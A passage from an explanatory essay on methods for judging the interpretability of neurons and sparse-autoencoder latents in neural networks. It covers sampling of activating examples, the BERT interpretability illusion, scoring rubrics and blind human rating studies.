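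In this invented example, a neuron is active on 5,200 of the million tokens in a corpus. On 200 of these, the text is about chess (concept A) and the activation is between 5 and 10. On the other 5,000, the text is a recipe (concept B) and the activation is between 0.5 and 3. Activations are spread evenly within each range.

The neuron's 200 strongest examples are all about chess, so a rater who sees the top 20 will write "chess" and give a high score. But recipes make up 96% of the tokens on which the neuron is active and about 85% of its summed activation. The 5,000 recipe tokens average 1.75 and add up to 8,750, while the 200 chess tokens average 7.5 and add up to 1,500.

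A latent active only on chess would have a similar set of top 20 examples, so the rater would score it no higher than the neuron. Showing only the strongest examples can hide the difference the test is supposed to measure. It can also make the latents seem more consistent than they are, if they are the units whose weaker activations are inconsistent.

The researcher could still show 20 examples but draw them at random from all 5,200. On average, fewer than one will be about chess, and 46% of the time none will be. The rater will write "recipes" and may dismiss a lone chess example as noise.

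Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the maximum into eleven equal-width intervals. For the invented neuron, each interval spans about 0.91. Recipes fall in the lowest four intervals, the fifth is empty, and chess falls in the top six. With two examples from each of the ten occupied intervals, the rater sees 12 about chess and 8 recipes. The rater can easily see that the neuron has two meanings, but chess now looks like the more common one.

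To sample by decile, the researcher sorts the 5,200 examples by strength and cuts the list into ten groups of 520. The top group contains the 200 chess examples and 320 recipes, and the other nine contain only recipes. If the rater sees two examples from each decile, they again see fewer than one chess example on average. This is the same average as for a random draw, because every decile holds equally many examples. Sampling by decile only ensures that the draw covers weak and strong activations evenly.

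| How the 20 examples are chosen | What the rater sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 chess | What activates the neuron most? |
| At random among activating examples | about 1 chess, 19 recipes | What is the text usually about when the neuron is active? |
| Two from each occupied equal-width interval | 12 chess, 8 recipes | Does the meaning change with the activation value? |
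| Two from each decile | about 1 chess, 19 recipes | Does the meaning hold from the weakest activating examples to the strongest, given how common each strength is? |

The drawback of equal-width intervals is that they depend on the maximum activation. If one odd token activated the neuron at 30, each interval would span 2.7 and only five would contain any tokens. That one token would have an interval to itself and could take up a fifth of the display. The maximum also tends to rise as the corpus grows, so two researchers with different amounts of text would divide the same neuron's activations differently. Deciles hardly move when an outlier appears, but this neuron's top decile runs from 2.8 to 10 and lumps both meanings together.

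Equal-width intervals seem the best of the four sampling schemes for detecting a second meaning, and a random draw seems best for estimating how common it is. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the sampling scheme, since this neuron could be rated a clean chess detector, a fairly clean recipe detector or polysemantic, depending on which scheme was used.

### Real units lower down the range

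In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a real neuron much like the invented one. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, responds to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals when less active. Weaker activations can also be related to the strong ones, as in neuron 140 of the same layer, which responds mostly to birds throughout its range but to different kinds at different strengths.

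A latent's meaning also tends to be less clear-cut at weaker activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this common and gives two examples. One latent's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another latent responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker activations relate to spacecraft. A rater who saw only the top examples would describe the nuclear latent too narrowly, which is a milder error than missing an unrelated meaning.

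Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a transcoder latent whose top seven deciles of activations occur inside Python docstrings (the explanatory text that programmers put in their code). The lower deciles occur in all sorts of text. A description based on the strongest examples would fit roughly 70% of this latent's activating examples, compared with 4% for the invented neuron.

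The Arabic-script latent in the Anthropic study shows how gradual the decline can be. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the latent's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Because Arabic script accounts for just 0.13% of all tokens, it is still about 190 times as likely as usual when the latent is barely active. A rater who sees four faint examples, only one of them Arabic, would probably call the latent inconsistent at that strength, because the rater can't see how rare Arabic is in the corpus.

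The strongest examples can also be atypical. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ran news articles from four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) through a small Llama model and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each category. The curves were roughly bell-shaped. For the neurons that responded most strongly to a category, the curves for different categories had different centers and overlapped little.

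They then read articles from several points along the range of a neuron associated with science and technology. Near the middle, the articles were about microprocessors. Near the upper end, technology mixed with business, as in an article on Wi-Fi subscription plans, and near the lower end it mixed with sports and world news. A rater who saw only the upper end might have written "technology companies" and never mentioned chips. But Haider and colleagues print only three articles for each point, so this example doesn't show how often that happens.

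### The BERT illusion

The top-activating examples also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this when interpreting neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings in the first dataset they used, but those meanings often disappeared when they tried another.

The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a marker at the start of each input, and its final layer turns that marker into 768 numbers that can serve as a summary of the sentence. Each number is a neuron in this study. The numbers can be negative, so no natural threshold separates active from inactive, and a neuron's top-activating sentences are those that give it the highest values.

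Neuron 221 is the main example. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activate it most strongly are questions about what songs mean, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the Wikipedia question-answering data, they begin with a date and describe a historical event. In the novels, they describe somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list looks consistent by itself, so a researcher with only one corpus would have had little reason to doubt an interpretation based on it.

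To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences from one corpus that most strongly activated a neuron, and others held the top ten for a random direction in the space of those 768 numbers. Baseline sets held ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it covered at least three sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

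| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns were also stronger in the top-activating sets, where they covered nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets. But the 14% baseline for random sets depends heavily on the rule that both annotators must agree. When each annotator's verdict is counted separately, the rate rises to about a third, so a study with one rater would probably find many more false patterns.

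Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues say they annotated 25 neurons, but they may have annotated fewer. The counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25, so they seem to have counted a neuron once for each corpus in which they examined it.

Researchers need to use more than one corpus, and either list the top examples from each corpus separately or sample further down the activation range. If they only pool the corpora and take the top ten examples, all ten could come from whichever corpus produces the highest activations.

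The result for random directions is more troubling for the comparison of latents with neurons. Two annotators agreed on a pattern about as often for an arbitrary direction as for a neuron, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten examples was no evidence that the neuron had a particular meaning in BERT. The same result might not hold for neurons in an MLP layer, because a function such as ReLU acts on each of them separately, which could lead the network to use them differently from other directions. No similar function acts on the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer. Still, the result shows why a study that relies on top examples needs the random-direction control.

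One of three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 numbers. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus. When they compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, even the strongest sentence from one corpus activated the neuron less than all ten from the other. Some of the change in meaning between corpora may therefore arise because the sentences come from different parts of the neuron's activation range, as with the chess neuron.

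Another possible explanation for why random directions looked so meaningful is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are then likely to include close neighbors, which share a subject even if the direction doesn't track it.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbors. The two distributions overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern, with an average overlap score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the other directions. This supports the explanation only moderately, because the score can range from 0 to 1 and the difference was not statistically significant in two of the four corpora taken separately.

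A few odd sentences worsened the illusion because they ranked among the top activations for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top-activating sentence for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions, and even when they removed the most isolated 10%.

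The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed widely in how readily they found patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some neurons in BERT do track something across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each of four corpora into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four corpora. By chance, a steady trend would appear in any one corpus 1.7% of the time and in all four almost never. These trends run through the whole range of activations, so a person reading ten sentences from one end could easily miss them.

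### Do weak activations matter?

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most to the network, which is a reason to concentrate on them. In their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step, so an activation of 10 moves the scores ten times as far as an activation of 1. In deeper models, later layers may amplify or ignore an activation, and the group says that its argument there rests on conjecture and heuristics.

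Weak activations could also come from interference between overlapping directions. If recipes have their own direction, and its cosine similarity with the chess unit's direction is 0.3, a recipe token of strength 10 adds 3 to the chess unit's activation. Later layers might have learned to ignore this interference. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE itself may cause a similar problem by learning a latent at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

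For the invented neuron, a chess token moves the output about four times as far as a recipe token on average, but there are 25 times as many recipe tokens. If the effect is proportional to the activation, recipes account for 85% of the neuron's total effect. Proportionality may undervalue strong activations, because the KL divergence, a common measure of how much the predicted probabilities change, grows with the square of small changes in the scores. But if the effect grows with the square of the activation, recipes still account for 61%. Chess accounts for most of the effect only if the effect grows much faster than the square (with the cube, recipes fall to 30%) or if later layers ignore activations below some threshold.

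By contrast, the Arabic latent's messy weak activations contribute relatively little. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the latent's activations by strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. Whether weak activations add up to much depends on how many there are, which a list of top examples doesn't show.

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effects in ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a standard test set of 50,000. The impact I(x) on an image x is the average of the two changes, with signs chosen so that a positive number means the neuron helps. The share of the impact that comes from the most strongly activating images is

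TI(β) = Σ_top |I(x)| / Σ_all |I(x)|

where the upper sum covers the fraction β of images that activate the neuron most. If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The average results were:

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

The 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly together account for very little of what it does, although an image in this group matters nearly eight times as much as an average image. Even in the last group of layers, where the neurons' impact is most concentrated, the top 10% of images account for only 39% of that impact.

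This is good evidence that weaker activations change the output, but not that the network uses them for anything. The formula takes absolute values, so an activation that makes the prediction worse counts as much as one that improves it, and interference would count too. The numbers also don't apply to sparse latents. Switching off a latent does nothing on tokens where it is already zero, so for a latent active on one token in a thousand, the top 0.2% of tokens includes its entire effect.

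*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested whether networks use only their highest activations by masking one activation range at a time in the last layer before an image network's classifier. Its results suggest that networks use activations of all sizes. But it also describes some activations as "unspecialized", meaning they can't be linked to a specific behavior and matter less than the others. La Rosa and colleagues had found these by grouping each neuron's activations by strength and searching for the combination of concepts that best fitted each group.

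Haider and colleagues also tested altering a neuron within only part of its activation range. For each concept, they took the neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and altered the neuron only when its activation fell between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. Compared with masking the whole neuron, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. Any narrower intervention should give some of that improvement, since it changes fewer activations. Still, suppressing the target concept this way would be hard if the neuron's different ranges did not carry different information.

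Quirke and colleagues tried to remove weak activations altogether by training transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. A language model judge gave these latents better interpretability scores on average. But replacing a layer of the model being studied with a binary transcoder worsened that model's predictions more than replacing it with an ordinary transcoder did. If weak activations were just noise, removing them should have made the latents cleaner with little harm to the predictions.

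Some of the binary transcoder's latents were also active extremely often, one of them on over half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. No latent in the ordinary transcoders was active on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each latent was active, the ordinary transcoders did slightly better. The researchers suspect that information from the low deciles had moved into the very frequent latents. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of weak activations, because setting every activation to 1 also removes the differences between strong ones.

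Sometimes a weaker activation has a meaning of its own. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models in which most weights are zero, describes a unit that helps the model count brackets. The unit takes one value outside a list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. If the highest value marks the deepest nesting, a rater who saw only the top examples would write "nested lists" and miss the unit's response to ordinary lists. The paper argues that fully understanding a unit means explaining how strongly it activates, or else claiming that the strength doesn't matter.

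On balance, strong activations deserve more attention per example, but that doesn't justify leaving out the rest, because the claim that a unit stands for one thing covers all of its activations. If weak activations are interference, showing them to raters does little harm, because researchers can report scores by strength and let readers decide how much to discount the weak ones. The Anthropic group reported scores this way and found that the higher intervals fitted the rater's interpretation better.

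### Clustering the examples first

Recent automated methods look for several meanings in a unit by grouping its examples before describing them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes up to 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups of similar texts, and has a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are alike, the unit counts as monosemantic. As a check, one co-author labeled the groups for six units without seeing the model's descriptions and rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. These ratings correlated highly with the automated scores.

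In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a broad explanation of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, break it into separate conditions, and group the similar ones. Neurons averaged about 2.2 to 5.5 groups, depending on the model and layer.

Clustering helps when the strongest examples mix several meanings, but it can't recover a meaning that isn't in the sample. Given the 200 strongest examples of the invented neuron, either method might split chess into openings and endgames and never find the recipes. PRISM's window also covers more of the activation range for sparse units than for dense ones. If a latent is active in fewer than 1% of excerpts, the top 1% includes every excerpt that activates it, even weakly. If a neuron is active in most excerpts, the top 1% includes only its strongest activations.

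## Rating units blind against a written rubric

Raters see examples from a unit's whole activation range and have to turn their impression into a number. Bricken and colleagues wrote a rubric that splits this judgment into steps and awards points for each. Other research groups have asked raters for a single verdict, such as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The rubric gives more information about each unit, but units with very different faults can get the same total.

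### Six steps and 14 points

Adam Jermyn, the study's only rater, wrote the rubric with his co-author Nick Turner. The rater looks at activating examples from every interval of the unit's range and at the unit's positive output effects, meaning the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. The steps are:

1. Form an interpretation from the activating examples and the output effects together.
2. Rate your confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3.
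3. Rate how well the highlighted tokens fit it, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how well the output effects fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some output effects don't fit, check whether they differ clearly in size from those that do. Give 1 point if so, and 0 if not or if the question doesn't apply.
6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The score is the sum of the points from steps 2 to 6. The five scales add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14 because a rater can't give full marks for both steps 4 and 5, which cover output effects. If every output effect fits, step 4 gives 3 points and step 5 doesn't apply. If some don't fit, step 4 gives at most 2 points and step 5 can add 1. A list with a few weak effects that don't fit can therefore score as high as one in which every effect fits.

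In Anthropic's one-layer model, a researcher can calculate a unit's output effects directly from the weights:

o_i = U W d_i

Here d_i is the latent's direction, W is the matrix that maps the MLP's activations into the residual stream, and U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, each entry of o_i is how much an activation of 1 raises or lowers one token's score. For a neuron, d_i has a 1 at the neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, so the same formula applies.

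Step 5 is needed because every token in the vocabulary gets a number this way, even tokens unrelated to what the latent responds to. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the numbers for a base64 latent, most tokens formed one large hump, which seems to be mainly interference from overlapping directions. Tokens highly specific to base64 formed a second hump at higher values. The humps blended gradually, partly because a token such as "fr" can occur in base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French. A rater gives the separation point when the tokens that don't fit sit clearly below those that do.

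### Scoring two invented units

Suppose a latent is active on numbers in recipes, as in "add *250*", "whisk in *3*" and "rest for *40*". The tokens it promotes most are "ml", "tablespoons" and "minutes"; "th" and "January" come next, at much lower values. The rater writes "a number in a recipe, just before its unit of measurement". One of the weaker examples comes from a chemistry protocol, so the rater takes a point off the consistency score.

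Now suppose a neuron is active on text from a rental agreement, a software license, council minutes, a football report and a prayer. It promotes "goal" and "oven" as strongly as "shall" and "pursuant". The rater writes "formal writing" but isn't very sure of it.

| Item | Recipe latent | "Formal writing" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0–3) | 3 | 1 |
| Consistency of activations (0–5) | 4 | 2 |
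| Consistency of output effects (0–3) | 2 | 1 |
| Separation (0–1) | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 3 | 1 |
| Total (maximum 14) | 13 | 5 |

The unit gets 0 if the rater can't think of any interpretation, because the examples and output effects then have nothing to fit.

### What the Anthropic rater found

Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median latent interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered a latent "quite interpretable" if it scored above 8, a threshold they called very subjective.

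The items other than consistency add up to at most 9 points, so an interval that scored 12 must have earned at least 3 of the 5 points for consistency. The typical latent interval therefore fitted its interpretation at least moderately well. The neurons' median was 0, so at least half of them scored 0, but some of the others may have scored as well as the latents.

One median is taken over neurons and the other over intervals of latents. The 412 intervals average about 2.5 per unit, although the sampling scheme divides each range into eleven. If Jermyn scored six intervals of one latent and one of another, the first latent counts six times as much in the median. Averaging within each latent first would avoid this, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of 12 points.

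Intervals with stronger activations were more consistent with the interpretation. Similarly, according to the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Anthropic later found in a much larger model corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But on the median text that activates it, Anthropic's own automated rating is that the latent is "irrelevant" to the bridge.

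Most of the text that activates a latent may fall in its weakest activation intervals, so a study that reports scores by interval should also report the share of activating examples in each.

Bricken and colleagues rated only a small sample because the work was slow. They didn't believe that their latents were completely monosemantic, and thought that some polysemanticity might remain undetected in the low activations. They also considered whether the results would hold for the units that matter most, and suggested that readers check by sorting the published latents and neurons by maximum activation or density. After looking through many latents, they concluded that these caveats did not affect the results. Their judgment is useful evidence because they know the material, but they were browsing a labeled display, so this check lacked the blinding that protected the original scores.

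### Three ways to score 11

Adding the items together gives a point for confidence the same weight as a point for consistency. In the table below, three invented cases all score 11, above the threshold of 8.

| Item | Latent interpreted as "English text" | Latent for the word "file" in a shuffled network | Weak interval of a good latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Consistency of activations | 5 | 5 | 2 |
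| Consistency of output effects | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Separation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The first interpretation is almost uninformative, because nearly any English example would fit it. The second is precise, but the latent only detects a word in the input, and the network has learned nothing. The third is good, but many of the examples in the interval don't fit it. A researcher would want to treat these cases differently but can't tell them apart from the total. Publishing the five item scores separately would make this possible without adding work for the rater.

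The items also overlap. Twenty examples that agree will make a rater confident, so the unit earns points twice for the same evidence. Raters can also gain confidence by giving up specificity. A cautious rater might choose "numbers in recipes" and lose a point for specificity, while a bolder one might choose "quantities of liquid in baking recipes" and gain it. A single rater's habits should affect latents and neurons in roughly the same way, but differences between raters make the scores noisier, so a study with several raters has to measure how far they agree.

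Another weakness is that the rater forms the interpretation and scores it on the same examples. People are good at finding a phrase that fits the examples they have seen, and this procedure doesn't test whether the phrase fits new ones. Bricken and colleagues used separate examples in their automated scoring, where Claude wrote an explanation from 49 examples and then used it to predict activations in 60 others. For the output effects, they showed Claude the ten most strongly promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, then tested it on tokens further down the list. Human raters could likewise write an interpretation from half of the examples and score it on the other half.

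Claude's examples also included random text and text where the tokens that most strongly activate the unit appeared in other contexts. These examples help show when an interpretation is too broad. Under the human rubric, the rater scores only activating examples, and the specificity item measures how narrowly the interpretation is worded, not whether the unit is inactive on other text.

A rater who labelled each of the three base64 latents "base64" could give all three high marks, because every example shown would be base64. To notice how the three differ, the rater would need to see, for each latent, base64 strings that don't activate it.

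A latent that merges several things can also have a specific interpretation. In their small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that seem to fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled them because the model could get the same effect without its MLP layer. Larger dictionaries contained many latents for "P", each active in different contexts and with different effects on the output. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged these latents. The interpretation "the letter P at the start of a word" would earn full marks for confidence, consistency and specificity, although the network seems to be doing several different things there.

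The opposite problem arises with interpretations that contain an "or". Suppose a neuron is active only on Korean text and HTTP requests. A rater could write "Korean text or HTTP requests", be quite sure of it, and find that every example fits. None of the six steps forbids this, so the neuron would get a high interpretability score even though it plainly stands for two things. To test for a single meaning, the rubric needs a rule about such interpretations or an extra item in which raters count the unrelated meanings they found.

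### Output effects in deeper networks

Looking at a latent's effects on the output can improve an interpretation. One latent in Anthropic's smallest SAE is most active on "the" in mathematical text, but it is also active on words such as "special". From the examples alone, a rater might write "the word *the* in mathematics" and mark "special" as inconsistent. But the latent promotes nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter", which suggests that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase in mathematical text, and "special" fits that interpretation.

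A DNA latent in the larger SAE is a similar case. It fires on the punctuation at the start of "5'-TCT" because the letters that follow should be DNA, though the punctuation isn't part of the sequence. A rater who didn't look at the latent's effects on the output might count this as an error.

However, raters need some knowledge of how text is split into tokens to judge the output effects. The latent that responds more to digits in base64 promotes largely the same tokens as the one that responds more to letters, but gives digits much lower weights. This makes sense because the tokenizer, which does the splitting, would have joined two neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token can't be a digit. A rater who didn't know this might expect digits to follow digits and take off a point.

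The scoring is also partly circular, because the rater uses the output effects to form the interpretation in step 1 and then awards points in step 4 when those effects fit the interpretation. This matters less if the examples alone suggest the same interpretation, which is another reason to have raters commit to one before they see the output list.

The bigger problem is that the formula U W d_i suits a one-layer model, where only the rescaling step comes between the MLP and the prediction. In a deeper network, later layers can respond to a latent and pass on something quite different. For example, a latent in an early layer might mark who is speaking in a dialogue, and later layers might use this to choose the right pronoun, but the tokens the latent promotes directly could look random. A rater following the Anthropic rubric would then give it no points for output effects and might call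 it less interpretable than a latent near the end of the network, where the list of directly promoted tokens makes more sense.

Ablation, meaning removing a latent and seeing what changes, is a better guide in that case. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on a text as far as the MLP layer, subtracted the latent's contribution f_i(x)d_i from the activation vector at each token, and ran the rest of the model. They then recorded the change in each token's predicted log-likelihood. If a latent is active on the second word of a sentence and removing it makes the third word less likely, the latent was helping to predict the third word. In a deeper model, the same procedure would include effects that pass through later layers. The rater could then judge whether the affected tokens fit the interpretation, although ablation shows the latent's effect only on the texts used.

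Jermyn's scores for latents from the shuffled network formed two clusters, one at 0, the typical neuron's score, and one above 0 but below the scores of the trained model's latents. The second cluster fell short partly because latents from the shuffled network get no points for output effects. If the rubric left out the items on output effects, a latent that responds perfectly to one word could score 11 out of 11 in either network.

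The automated scores that Heap and colleagues used have no such penalty, which may be one reason those scores separated trained from random networks so poorly. A human study that dropped the output items might find a smaller difference too.

### What a weak interval's score means

Jermyn scored each interval in light of one overall interpretation of the unit. Only the consistency item in step 3 clearly changes from interval to interval, because confidence and specificity concern the interpretation, and the list of output effects is the same however strongly the unit is active.

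If he gave those other scores once per unit and used them for every interval, an interval could get a high total with no fitting examples. With full marks for confidence, output effects and specificity, it would score 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 9, which is above the threshold for "quite interpretable". Two intervals of the same latent could then differ by at most 5 points, so the decline from strong to weak activations would look smaller than it was. If he judged his confidence again for each interval, a bad interval would score lower. Reporting the consistency item separately for each interval avoids the problem either way.

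Because the rater writes the interpretation before scoring consistency, a low score can also mean two different things. The invented neuron from the previous section responds strongly to chess and weakly to recipes. A rater who has written "chess" will give the recipe intervals 0 for consistency, the same score they would give intervals full of unrelated text. The score therefore doesn't show that the recipes have a clear meaning, which a researcher studying polysemantic neurons would want to know.

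Under the rubric, the rater looks at all the intervals before forming an interpretation, so a careful rater may notice the recipes. The strongest examples are still likely to shape the first guess, and a rater who has guessed "chess" may too readily accept a weak example that mentions a checkerboard cake. A second rater could score each interval without seeing the others or the first rater's interpretation. If this rater writes "recipes", the neuron has a second meaning. If this rater finds no pattern, the weak activations may be noise, or the pattern may be too subtle for a person to see.

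### Yes, maybe or no

A single verdict takes less time than five scores, so a study can use more raters and cover more layers. Researchers also don't have to decide how much weight to give specificity. But a single verdict combines qualities that the rubric scores separately, so two raters may say "yes" for different reasons.

Before Anthropic researchers turned to SAEs, they tried to make neurons themselves easier to interpret by changing the activation function. The function in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each neuron's value by the softmax of the layer's values, which favors the largest ones and suppresses the rest. In randomized, blinded experiments, people simply decided whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what a neuron responded to. They could for 60% of the neurons with the new function and 35% of those in ordinary networks,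 although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

The 35% figure roughly agrees with the later rubric study. If only about a third of ordinary neurons suggest a clear hypothesis, the median neuron doesn't, and would score 0 on the rubric. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different networks and displays. Elhage and colleagues also warned that their change might make some features easier to interpret by hiding others. A rater looking mainly at strong activations would be unlikely to notice this.

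*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used a three-way verdict to compare ordinary SAEs with Gated SAEs. An ordinary SAE penalizes latent activations, which makes them systematically too small. For example, if a latent's activation f should be 1 and the penalty constant λ is 1, the SAE minimizes (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½. A Gated SAE decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first decision. It needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct the model's activations equally well. Raters checked whether this improvement had made the latents harder to understand.

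Five people rated latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated latents from Gemma-7B, two open language models. For Pythia, the researchers trained both kinds of SAE at three places in each of five layers, making 15 pairs. Each rater judged one randomly chosen latent from each SAE, which gives 5 × 15 × 2 = 150 latents. For Gemma there were 12 pairs. Six raters judged one latent per SAE and the seventh judged two per SAE, for a total of 192 latents.

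The raters saw the latents in random order, without being told which SAE, layer or part of the network they came from. The researchers ran the latents from Gemma's attention layers separately because of a technical problem, so the raters knew which latents those were. For each latent, the rater decided whether some explanation fitted its behavior, "in particular for its highest activating examples", wrote the explanation down, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable.

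Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They then paired each Gated latent with an ordinary latent that the same person had rated from the same place in the same model, so a strict rater or a hard-to-interpret layer would affect both equally. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to about one latent in eight moving up a step.

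The p-value was 0.060, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If Gated latents were no more interpretable than ordinary ones, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The p-values for the two models separately were 0.15 and 0.13. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to ordinary ones. That seems right, since the results make it unlikely that Gated latents are much worse, though they can't establish whether they are slightly better.

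The instruction to concentrate on the highest activating examples may have hidden some of the difference. Gated SAEs have a threshold that switches off weak activations. Ordinary SAEs lack one, so they tend to have many latents that are active at low values. Any improvement in interpretability from the threshold should therefore appear mainly among the weak activations, which the raters paid less attention to. Also, only one person rated each latent, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

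Two other studies from 2024 produced similar results. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared Gated SAEs with two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Blinded raters found the three designs about equally interpretable. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) compared 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE. Roughly four in five latents of each kind seemed interpretable, but more of the SAE's latents appeared to respond to a single token whatever the context, a difference the count doesn't show.

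| Study | What raters compared | Form of the judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Neurons with neurons | Whether a clear hypothesis comes quickly | 60% with the new activation function, 35% without |
| Bricken and colleagues | Latents with neurons | Rubric, 0 to 14 | Median of 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated latents with ordinary latents | Yes, maybe or no | 0.13 higher for Gated latents on a scale of 0 to 2, not statistically significant |
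| *Jumping Ahead* | Latents of three SAE designs | Blind verdict on interpretability | About equal |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoder latents with SAE latents | Blind verdict on interpretability | Roughly four in five for both |

Only one of these five studies compares latents with neurons. The other four are sometimes relevant to that comparison but can't replace it. If raters find Gated latents about as interpretable as ordinary latents, for instance, both kinds could be far more interpretable than neurons or only slightly more. The blind-rating evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons therefore comes mainly from one person's scores for 162 units in a one-layer model. He found a very large difference, so another rater would probably find one in the same direction. The size of the difference in a modern network, with outside raters and a different rubric, is much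 less certain.

### Experts and crowds

More recent studies, such as the PRISM study, have often asked people to check descriptions of units rather than to compare latents with neurons. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged descriptions of neurons in image networks.

These workers often made mistakes, so the researchers estimated the error rate and took steps to reduce its effect. Those steps couldn't make up for knowledge the workers lacked. The researchers warn that a crowd may therefore favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for more complex concepts.

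Crowd raters' unfamiliarity with technical text could bias a comparison of latents with neurons. A crowd could recognize a latent for recipes but might give a low score to one for base64, DNA or LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to write papers. Many of the clean latents that Anthropic describes respond to such technical text. If neurons mix it with everyday English, a crowd might find a few familiar examples in a neuron and none in the latent. An expert would be more likely to recognize what the latent's examples share and to notice that the neuron's are mixed.

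*Beyond Top Activations* also shows how to measure such errors before the main study. Its researchers tested their raters on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some of those labels are wrong, so they chose categories that seemed relatively unambiguous. For text, raters could first judge invented units with known meanings, some everyday and some technical. A rater who scores the everyday units correctly but not the technical ones shouldn't rate latents for computer code.

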